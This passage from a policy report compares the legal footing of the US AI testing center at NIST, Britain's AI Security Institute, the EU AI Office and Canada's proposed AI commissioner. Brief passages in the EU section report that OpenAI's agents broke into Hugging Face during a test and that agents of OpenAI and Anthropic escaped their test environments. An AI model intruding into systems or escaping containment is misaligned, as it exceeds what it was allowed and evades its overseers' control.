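Some testing of AI models would also continue at NIST without the center. In July 2026 the agency launched AI Technology Evaluation, a program that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The program would be a poor substitute for the center's tests because it measures how well models do useful work, and a model with an excellent grade in genomics could still be dangerous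 in the hands of someone trying to make a pathogen.

### Did NIST protect the center or confine it?

Supporters of the current arrangement can point out that both parties like NIST. At the hearing on 14 January 2026, Democrats attacked Kratsios over the administration's campaign against AI regulation (Lima-Strong, 2026, introduction to *Transcript*). Yet the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Haley Stevens of Michigan, praised NIST as the "little agency that could" (Stevens, 2026, *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan*). Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full committee, has endorsed authorizing the center at NIST because of its evaluations, which he called essential to national security (*Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*).

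NIST also has standing with companies. Without federal rules on AI, they often look to its guidelines for common standards, according to Gross (2025), in *NIST’s AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*. A new White House office would have had to earn that reputation and would have been more clearly associated with one president.

Being part of NIST probably helped the center most when Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, though the protection was political rather than legal. NIST already worked on standards and helped industry, so Lutnick could keep much the same team and describe its work in those terms. That would have been harder if Biden had put the institute inside a regulator.

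The argument that NIST confined the center starts with the agency's founding law, which lists "to assist industry" as its first function. That is an awkward mission for a body that looks for faults in industry's products. Kratsios wanted the center to move further toward NIST's traditional work. He told the January hearing that standards were "the focus that they should have", because good standards would help AI spread across many industries. He did not want to starve the center, though, and has also told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He and Obernolte both supported writing the center into law, but they wanted different work from it, since Obernolte put so much weight on evaluations.

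In practice, it is hard to write good standards without testing anything. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an AI agent booking a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Someone has to run agents through many such tasks to learn what a standard test should record. Executive Gov reported that the October incident practices drew on the center's own experience of testing advanced models. On 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

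So a center that concentrated on standards would still need to test models. It would have much less need to publish the results for a named model, because it would use them mainly to improve its guidance. That fits what the center has published since the halt. Officials may also have thought guidance was safer because Congress requires it, but no one has reported that.

Moving the center out of NIST would not have let it compel developers to submit to tests unless Congress had given the new agency that power. Trump's cyber testing process is also voluntary, although more powerful agencies lead it. The move might not have made the center's work any more open, either. The White House finalized the framework for the cyber testing process in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but still had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House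 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The argument that NIST confines the center is more convincing for classified work. NIST's laws do not prevent the center from doing such work, and the May agreements allowed for it. But Lutnick had asked the center to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and when the White House wanted secret tests of hacking ability a year later, it turned to the NSA, whose main business is secret intelligence. NIST's role as a measurement laboratory made it easy to keep the center there in 2025, but also made the center easy to pass over in 2026.

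## Why does the UK institute have no statute, and how has it fared without one?

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute because ministers didn't need one to create it, and the bill that would have changed its status was never introduced in Parliament. The institute has outlasted both the government that founded it and the department that housed it. Its legal basis is as weak as the US center's, but it has kept more of its work and continues to publish.

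### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* describes it as a "government start-up" that aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

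Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government launched it on 2 November. That day, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, technology secretary Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a "more permanent structure". The government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used the phrase "permanent footing", but neither phrase had any legal effect.

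Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), as a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament in the monarch's name. Members of Parliament (MPs) can debate such a paper, but it takes effect without their approval. Ministers also divided up the taskforce's work. According to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), the institute took the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the search for new uses of AI in public services.

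Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Parliament received a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), ten days after the renaming.

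The biggest upheaval came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister. On his first day he abolished DSIT, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers the move in half a sentence.

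### How ministers can do this without a law

In British law the government acts as the Crown, which can do many of the things a private person can, such as hire staff, rent offices and sign contracts. Ministers need no act of Parliament for this, as long as they don't contradict an existing one. They do need an act to fine people or force them to hand something over. A team can therefore test models under the Crown's ordinary powers if the developers agree, but it would need an act to force developers to hand models over.

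Parliament's main role is to approve spending. Each year it passes acts that authorize departments to spend up to certain totals. Those totals cover broad areas of work, so MPs do not normally vote on a unit as small as the institute. Under a 1932 understanding between the Treasury and the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, a department's lasting functions should normally have a specific statute behind them. But the understanding has exceptions, and it is a convention that a court would not enforce against a minister.

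The prime minister also decides which department does what, and can tell Parliament afterwards. Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records, shows that Starmer's government renamed the housing ministry on 10 July 2024 and told MPs later that month. A year later Starmer moved responsibility for the government's own cybersecurity from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, "effective immediately" (*Machinery of Government*, Starmer, 2025). DSIT had that job for about 13 months before Burnham abolished the department.

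The institute has the simplest of several legal forms that it could have:

| Form | Legal position | How it closes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | Part of the department | A minister decides | AI Security Institute |
| Executive agency | Still part of the department, but with its own chief executive and accounts | A minister decides | Public Health England |
| Statutory public body | Usually a separate legal person, with functions set by an act | Parliament passes another act, unless the first one gives ministers a power to close it | Ofcom, the communications regulator |

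An executive agency is hardly any safer from closure than a unit, though it looks more independent. In August 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the health secretary announced that he would replace Public Health England, an agency with thousands of staff. The agency closed the next year without an act of Parliament.

A statutory body takes longer to set up because the government has to find time for a bill. Great British Railways, the planned public rail body, needed a bill, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. But an act can limit what later ministers do. Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a funder of high-risk research, in 2022 and let ministers dissolve it by regulations, but only after ten years. A later Parliament could still repeal that limit.

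### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, a pledge that a member of the Lords later quoted back to ministers, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The pledge did not address the institute's status. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in looser terms, but the government listed no AI bill.

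Kyle came closest to promising the institute a new status. Soon after taking office, he told executives from Google, Microsoft and other companies that a coming AI bill would turn it into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The phrase was vague, because in Whitehall "arm's length" can describe an executive agency as well as a statutory body. The institute's protection would have depended on the text of the bill.

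In June 2025 the government postponed a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report, says ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. This tied the institute's future to a bitter dispute over whether developers may train models on musicians' and writers' work without permission.

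The next month an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. A junior minister replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This became the government's standard answer. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, though it did contain a bill on regulation and growth that would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

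Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked in June 2026 why the government had dropped its commitment. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that AI has many uses and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument against a single law for every use of AI, but a weaker one against a statute for the institute, which tests general-purpose models before anyone uses them in a particular sector.

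Burnham's government has been more open to legislation but has not committed to any for the institute. Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham promoted to attend cabinet as AI minister, said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models. Speakers at an event in Parliament that day called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The government also refused to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

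A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers that Sobel chairs, added to the pressure. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for an AI bill and a single regulator, and notes that companies deal with the institute voluntarily because it has no statutory power. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the regulator would be able to test systems before release and withdraw dangerous ones. Creating a regulator would not necessarily help the institute. Ministers could build the regulator around it, or the regulator could take over its main task, much as the cyber testing process under the NSA, CISA and the Treasury bypassed the US center.

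The government's reply was due by 14 November. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that "we will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He was referring to changes to a cybersecurity bill already before the Lords, such as the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power or timetable. The deadline for the reply passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

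The institute's legal status has been unresolved for more than two years because ministers attached it to a law regulating AI companies, which raised harder questions. When they lost interest in that law, they also stopped pursuing a legal basis for the institute. A short bill dealing only with the institute would have avoided the copyright dispute, but ministers had little reason to spend parliamentary time on one because the institute was already operating, with staff and access to models.

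### What the institute kept

The institute's technical work grew under both parties. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute said it had 23 technical researchers. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report republished by The Indian Express. In October the government promised it more money. Lloyd told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings.

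Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" with its new name in 2025, and this was mostly true of the testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a December 2025 report on trends in advanced AI, which drew on two years of tests in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The institute was therefore working on those subjects before Kyle made them its stated focus.

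But his announcement did narrow the mandate by excluding bias, and it brought the institute closer to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the Home Office. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, described this as a turn toward defense and national security. That is fair as a description of the institute's new partners, though the continued testing suggests a smaller break than the group feared. Kyle could make the change without asking MPs, just as Lutnick could in Washington four months later.

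The institute has a better record on publication than the US center. The December report stated that the safeguards on every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings within six days. No minister is reported to have stopped or altered a result.

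The institute's independence is still largely untested, because these findings criticized companies' products and not government policy. DSIT also stressed that the trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". A harder test would come if the institute found a model too dangerous to release while ministers were courting its developer for investment. No law would oblige the government to let the institute publish that finding.

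Burnham's reorganization disrupted departmental staffing and parliamentary oversight more than the institute's testing. Two weeks after he abolished DSIT, a committee of MPs complained that it was still unclear where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. Raconteur reported that Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganizations. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked in July for a meeting and received no confirmation until that week.

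A statute could have named a minister responsible for the institute and required regular reports to Parliament. It would not have prevented the move to the Cabinet Office unless it also specified the host department. The Cabinet Office may even be a better host, since it is closer to the prime minister and Narayan works partly from there.

The most serious threat to the institute's work in 2026 came from the US government. In September, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers while it carried out a review. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* calls this a ban, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The institute said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic,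 nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited talks with the US government and admitted that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British legislation could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have overruled a request from the White House. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have kept its model off the British market.

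### How much depends on agreement between the parties

In the June 2026 debate Harper praised the institute as something "which we set up and the current Government have retained", and Lloyd, for Labour, said she heartily agreed with him. Sunak was still defending the institute in the press that spring. Hogarth has stayed as chair of the team under three prime ministers, and Harper pointed out that Matt Clifford, an AI adviser Sunak brought in, had also worked for Starmer.

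The institute probably survived mainly because Britain's incoming government wanted the same work to continue. American officials also kept the US center, but they later disagreed about its purpose and whether to publish its results. The two bodies had such similar legal positions that the law can't explain much of this difference.

Some of the agreement may come from the institute's lack of powers. Companies have little reason to lobby against testers they can refuse, and ministers can cite the institute's expertise without defending a decision to block a model. A statute that only preserved the existing arrangement would probably keep this support, but one that let the institute compel companies might not. Harper, who was pleased with the institute, said in the same debate that he opposed a single AI regulator.

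## How firmly does EU law hold the AI Office in place?

EU law protects the AI Office's work much better than it protects the Office as an organisation. The Office has powers that the American and British bodies lack. It can demand documents from an AI company, test a model without the company's consent and prepare a case that leads to a fine. These powers come from the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot change on its own. But the Commission created the Office by its own decision, and it could replace that decision without anyone else's approval.

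### A decision first, then a law

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, pass most EU laws. Their negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Before the formal votes on the Act, the European Commission founded the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act did.

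The decision makes the Office part of the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT. The Office follows that department's annual plan and the Commission's internal procedures, and the department had to staff it largely by reassigning its own officials. According to a footnote in the decision, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category for shared services such as the one that recruits EU officials.

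Most of the tasks in the decision anticipate the AI Act. They include developing ways to evaluate the most capable models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible violations. Under the decision, the Office must also promote the use of AI and Europe's competitiveness. NIST has a similar mix of technical scrutiny and help for industry. The Commission can change the Office's balance between the two by amending its own decision, and it noted in the preamble that it might revise the text once the Act was law.

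The Commission also chose the Office's internal structure. According to *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, a wiki entry, the Commission approved the units and appointments that took effect on 16 June 2024, three days after the date of the AI Act. The Act did not specify the units or the appointments.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the law and supervise AI, as set out in the January 2024 decision. Under the same article, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Both passages appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, an annotated copy of the law.

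This definition weakens provisions that seem to protect the Office. Under Article 64, the Commission "shall" develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office". But Article 3(47) requires "the AI Office" to be read as "the Commission", so the Commission has to develop expertise through the Commission. A court might hesitate to leave the words "through the AI Office" without effect, and could require some identifiable office. But since the Act defines the Office as a function, another department that did the same work would probably meet that requirement.

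Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office, but preserves the Commission's power to organize itself.

The enforcement powers are much more solid. Here is what could happen to a developer that sold a model in Europe and refused to cooperate:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and other information about how the developer meets its obligations.
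2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

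Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights, and the developer can take a fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

The power to penalize a developer that refuses a test would survive if the Commission renamed the Office, replaced its head or gave its work to another department. The main weakness is that nearly all these provisions allow the Commission to act without requiring it to. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer under Article 89, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models under Article 90, but neither can force the Commission to open a case.

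### Who can undo what

| Change | Who decides | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the Office, split it or move it to another department | Commission | None beyond amending the 2024 decision |
| Replace its head | Commission | Ordinary staff rules |
| Reassign many of its staff | Commission | A general duty, added in 2026, to give the Office adequate resources |
| Abolish the Office and give its work to another department | Commission | Possibly Article 64 |
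| Open fewer cases | Commission | Almost none |
| Remove the power to fine model developers | Parliament and Council | A new law, which the Commission must propose |
| Postpone companies' obligations | Parliament and Council | A new law, which the Commission must propose |
| Turn the Office into an independent agency | Parliament and Council | A new law, which the Commission must propose |

If the Commission abolished the Office, Parliament, the Council or any member state could challenge the decision at the Court of Justice without showing that it had harmed them. That is an advantage over the United States, where a case needs someone with a right to sue. But they might well lose, given Article 3(47), and a court can't easily judge whether a reorganized department works hard enough at its job.

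Changing the Act takes a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to propose a bill but can't introduce one themselves, so a Commission that wants to keep its powers over AI companies can block a repeal by not proposing one. The Office is at greater risk from a Commission that has lost interest in it, which could reduce the Office immediately and propose a weaker law later.

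A single election is unlikely to produce that situation, because voters elect Parliament every five years, a new Commission follows, and national governments change on their own schedules. The Office has already been through one change of Commission. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who signed the 2024 decision, left that September, and Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy that December. This was a mild test of the Office's durability, though, because Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president.

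### The agency that Parliament wanted

In the version of the AI Act that it adopted in June 2023, Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with legal personality, its own management board and an executive director. The Commission could not have merged or abolished that body by amending an internal decision.

The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have had firmer legal protection but much less power than the present one. It would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities, which would have kept the power to fine companies. It would also have monitored developers of the most capable models and held regular discussions with them.

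Negotiators scaled the planned agency back to an office inside the Commission, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post relaying a Euractiv report. In January 2024, the extent of the Office's autonomy was still a sensitive subject within the Commission. The negotiations were private, so one can only guess why they dropped the agency.

The Commission probably chose an office over a separate agency partly to save time and money. An agency needs a founding law, a seat, a board and its own administration. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which the Commission proposed in July 2021, began work only in mid-2025. The Commission could set up an office in DG CONNECT within weeks, using people and money it already had.

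The negotiators also decided to enforce the rules for general-purpose models centrally, which made it legally awkward to use an agency. EU case law limits how much discretion the legislature can give to an agency. In the leading case, *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company successfully challenged its bill under a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize scrap metal. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run the scheme. The court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the other body in effect makes policy.

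The court took a more relaxed view in 2014, when it let the EU's securities markets agency keep its power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Britain had challenged the power, but the court upheld it because the law set out when and how the agency could act, required it to consult others and made any ban temporary. The same agency can also fine credit rating agencies, under a law that lists the violations and the range of fines for each.

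Case law therefore did not rule out an AI agency. An agency could have requested documents and tested models without much legal risk. A decision to pull a model off the market is harder to justify under the *Meroni* rule, because officials have to weigh uncertain dangers against the model's benefits with few settled criteria. Parliament and the Council could have let an agency do the testing and left the final decision to the Commission. They did something similar for failing banks, where a separate board draws up the rescue or closure plan and the Commission has to endorse it.

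That arrangement would have given the testers some distance from the Commission's other interests. For example, the Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and the commissioners who might have to approve a fine on an American AI company also want good trade terms from Washington. If an independent agency had done the testing, commissioners could still have declined to impose the fine, but it would have been harder for them to influence the findings.

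Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and resources and whether to upgrade it. The Commission is unlikely to recommend making the Office an independent agency, because it would lose control of part of its own staff.

### How quickly the law changed

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act when it was less than two years old, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment is a useful test of how firmly the Act holds anything in place.

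The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), mainly because preparations had fallen behind. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

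The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety rules. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

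Parliament and the Council were in a hurry to agree on changes because the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. If they had not agreed by then, the original rules would have taken effect. A statute has the advantage that its existing text applies until politicians agree on a new one, even when most of them want to change it.

The European Union text of the amendments changed several deadlines and added a prohibition:

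| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| New ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

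The legislators postponed many companies' obligations but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. While negotiations were still under way, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay concerned high-risk systems and did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The final text did not change those articles or the definition of the AI Office.

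They also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The Office is also responsible for AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI offers a chatbot based on its own model, the Office supervises both, but if an unrelated company builds a tutoring app on that model, a national authority supervises the app. National authorities also remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and most financial services.

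For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter company premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises legally binding and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys certain orders. These powers applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The articles on general-purpose models contain no matching right to inspect premises, so officials have stronger tools for investigating a chatbot than for investigating the model it runs on.

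Another new provision, Article 75d, requires the Office to publish its decisions on these AI systems, with the names of the companies and any penalties. This applies to decisions that a company broke the rules, decisions to accept its promises, and decisions to close a case because there were no grounds for action. The US center has no such duty. But Article 75d does not cover general-purpose models, and it does not require the Office to publish test results if no formal decision follows. The Commission could therefore avoid an embarrassing publication by not opening a case.

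Under Article 3(47), the Office's powers still all belong to the Commission, although the new articles often describe the Office as if it were a separate authority that issues decisions and answers for them in court. The Omnibus gave the Office more work and influence but very little protection against reorganization. The only protection it added is a duty, subject to the annual budget, to give the Office "adequate resources".

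The Omnibus shows that an EU law can change within a year if the Commission, Parliament and the Council all want it to. They could use the same procedure to cut the Office's powers, but opponents would have months to read the drafts and object, and could block the cut by persuading either Parliament or the Council. By contrast, Howard Lutnick rewrote the US center's tasks in a single statement, and Peter Kyle narrowed the British institute's focus without a vote.

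### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models had to follow the Act from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them. According to the European Commission, the Office used that time for technical discussions about how developers assessed and reduced risks. Most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused.

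The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

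Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more credible because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office.

The requests seem to have been legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI *systems*, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. These requests, however, went to developers of *models*, and Article 91 obliges those developers to supply the information. Mondaq also calls the requests legally binding and notes that ignoring one can lead to a fine.

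In September the Commission became more forceful in public. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October several outlets described the Commission's next steps as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one of the articles that did so, relied on a Euronews report.

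That description was probably too strong. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions about their agents' escapes, including how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. A few days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her wording suggests that no formal investigation was open at that point.

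Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A legal duty to report therefore doesn't give the Office complete information, partly because, as she noted, developers don't always know what their agents are doing. The duty still puts the Office in a better position than the US center, which can only ask developers to share what they learned.

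By early December, no fine or formal finding against a developer under the Act had been reported. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the absence of penalties doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to impose them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

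The Commission has reasons to be cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The fine suggests American pressure doesn't always deter the Commission. But AI developers could expect similar support from Washington, and the AI Office has no independent board that could insist on a penalty the commissioners wanted to avoid.

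On 2 December, the new ban on sexual deepfakes gave the Office another enforcement task, which it shares with national authorities. That day the Commission used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, to send Google, Apple and Meta questions about deepfake apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). That law suited the questions, which concerned app stores and search results. The case shows that the Commission can act on some AI risks without using the AI Act or relying on the Office.

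The agents' escapes may lead to the first serious legal dispute over the Commission's powers. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not models that a developer is still testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They have a good textual argument, because Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model's release. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The lawyers' objection would be weaker if the agents had used a model already on sale in Europe.

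If the Court of Justice agreed with the lawyers, the Commission would have to propose another amendment and persuade Parliament and the Council to pass it, because giving the Office a new task would not close the gap.

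## What would Canada's AI bill have created, and why did a ministerial institute outlast it?

Canada's government introduced an AI bill while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The bill would have created an AI and Data Commissioner, a civil servant whom a minister could choose, overrule and replace. It died in January 2025. Eight weeks earlier, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who had introduced the bill, had launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute without a new law, and the institute is still operating.

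### What the bill would have regulated

Bill C-27, which Champagne introduced on 16 June 2022, contained three proposed laws. One would have replaced the rules on how businesses handle personal information, and another would have set up a tribunal for privacy cases. The third, in Part 3 of the bill, was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have applied only to the private sector, according to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, which Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) wrote for the Library of Parliament.

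Most of the bill's duties concerned "high-impact" AI systems, a term it left the cabinet to define by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to look for risks of harm and biased output, reduce them, and publish a plain-language description of the system. If the system caused material harm, the company would have had to tell the minister.

The minister could have demanded the company's records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, and ordered it to fix what the audit found. If a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it. A company that broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Anyone who recklessly released a system that then seriously hurt people could have gone to prison for almost five years.

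The 2022 text was poorly suited to the dangers that AI safety bodies usually test for. It defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, and its drafters were at least as concerned with discrimination as with these harms. The cabinet might have extended the regulations to cover a model that could help someone build a weapon, but the bill did not require it to.

### A commissioner inside the department

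Section 33 provided for the Commissioner, a senior official of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) who would help the minister administer and enforce the law. The section begins "The Minister may designate a senior official of the department", according to the consolidated text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023).

As with the Korean institute, the word "may" meant the minister could have left the post empty. To fill it, the minister would have picked one of the department's officials, without needing approval from the cabinet or Parliament. Section 33 set no term and no grounds for removal, so the minister could presumably have given the title to someone else at any time.

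The Commissioner would also have started with no powers. The minister could have delegated any power under this part of AIDA except the power to make regulations, but wouldn't have had to delegate any.

The drafters knew how to design a more independent office, because the same bill included one, the privacy tribunal. The bill itself established the tribunal rather than leaving that choice to a minister, although the cabinet would have decided when this part of the law took effect. The cabinet would have appointed members for up to five years and could have removed them only for cause, but Charland and colleagues note that the bill did not define "cause". The tribunal would also have had to publish its decisions with reasons.

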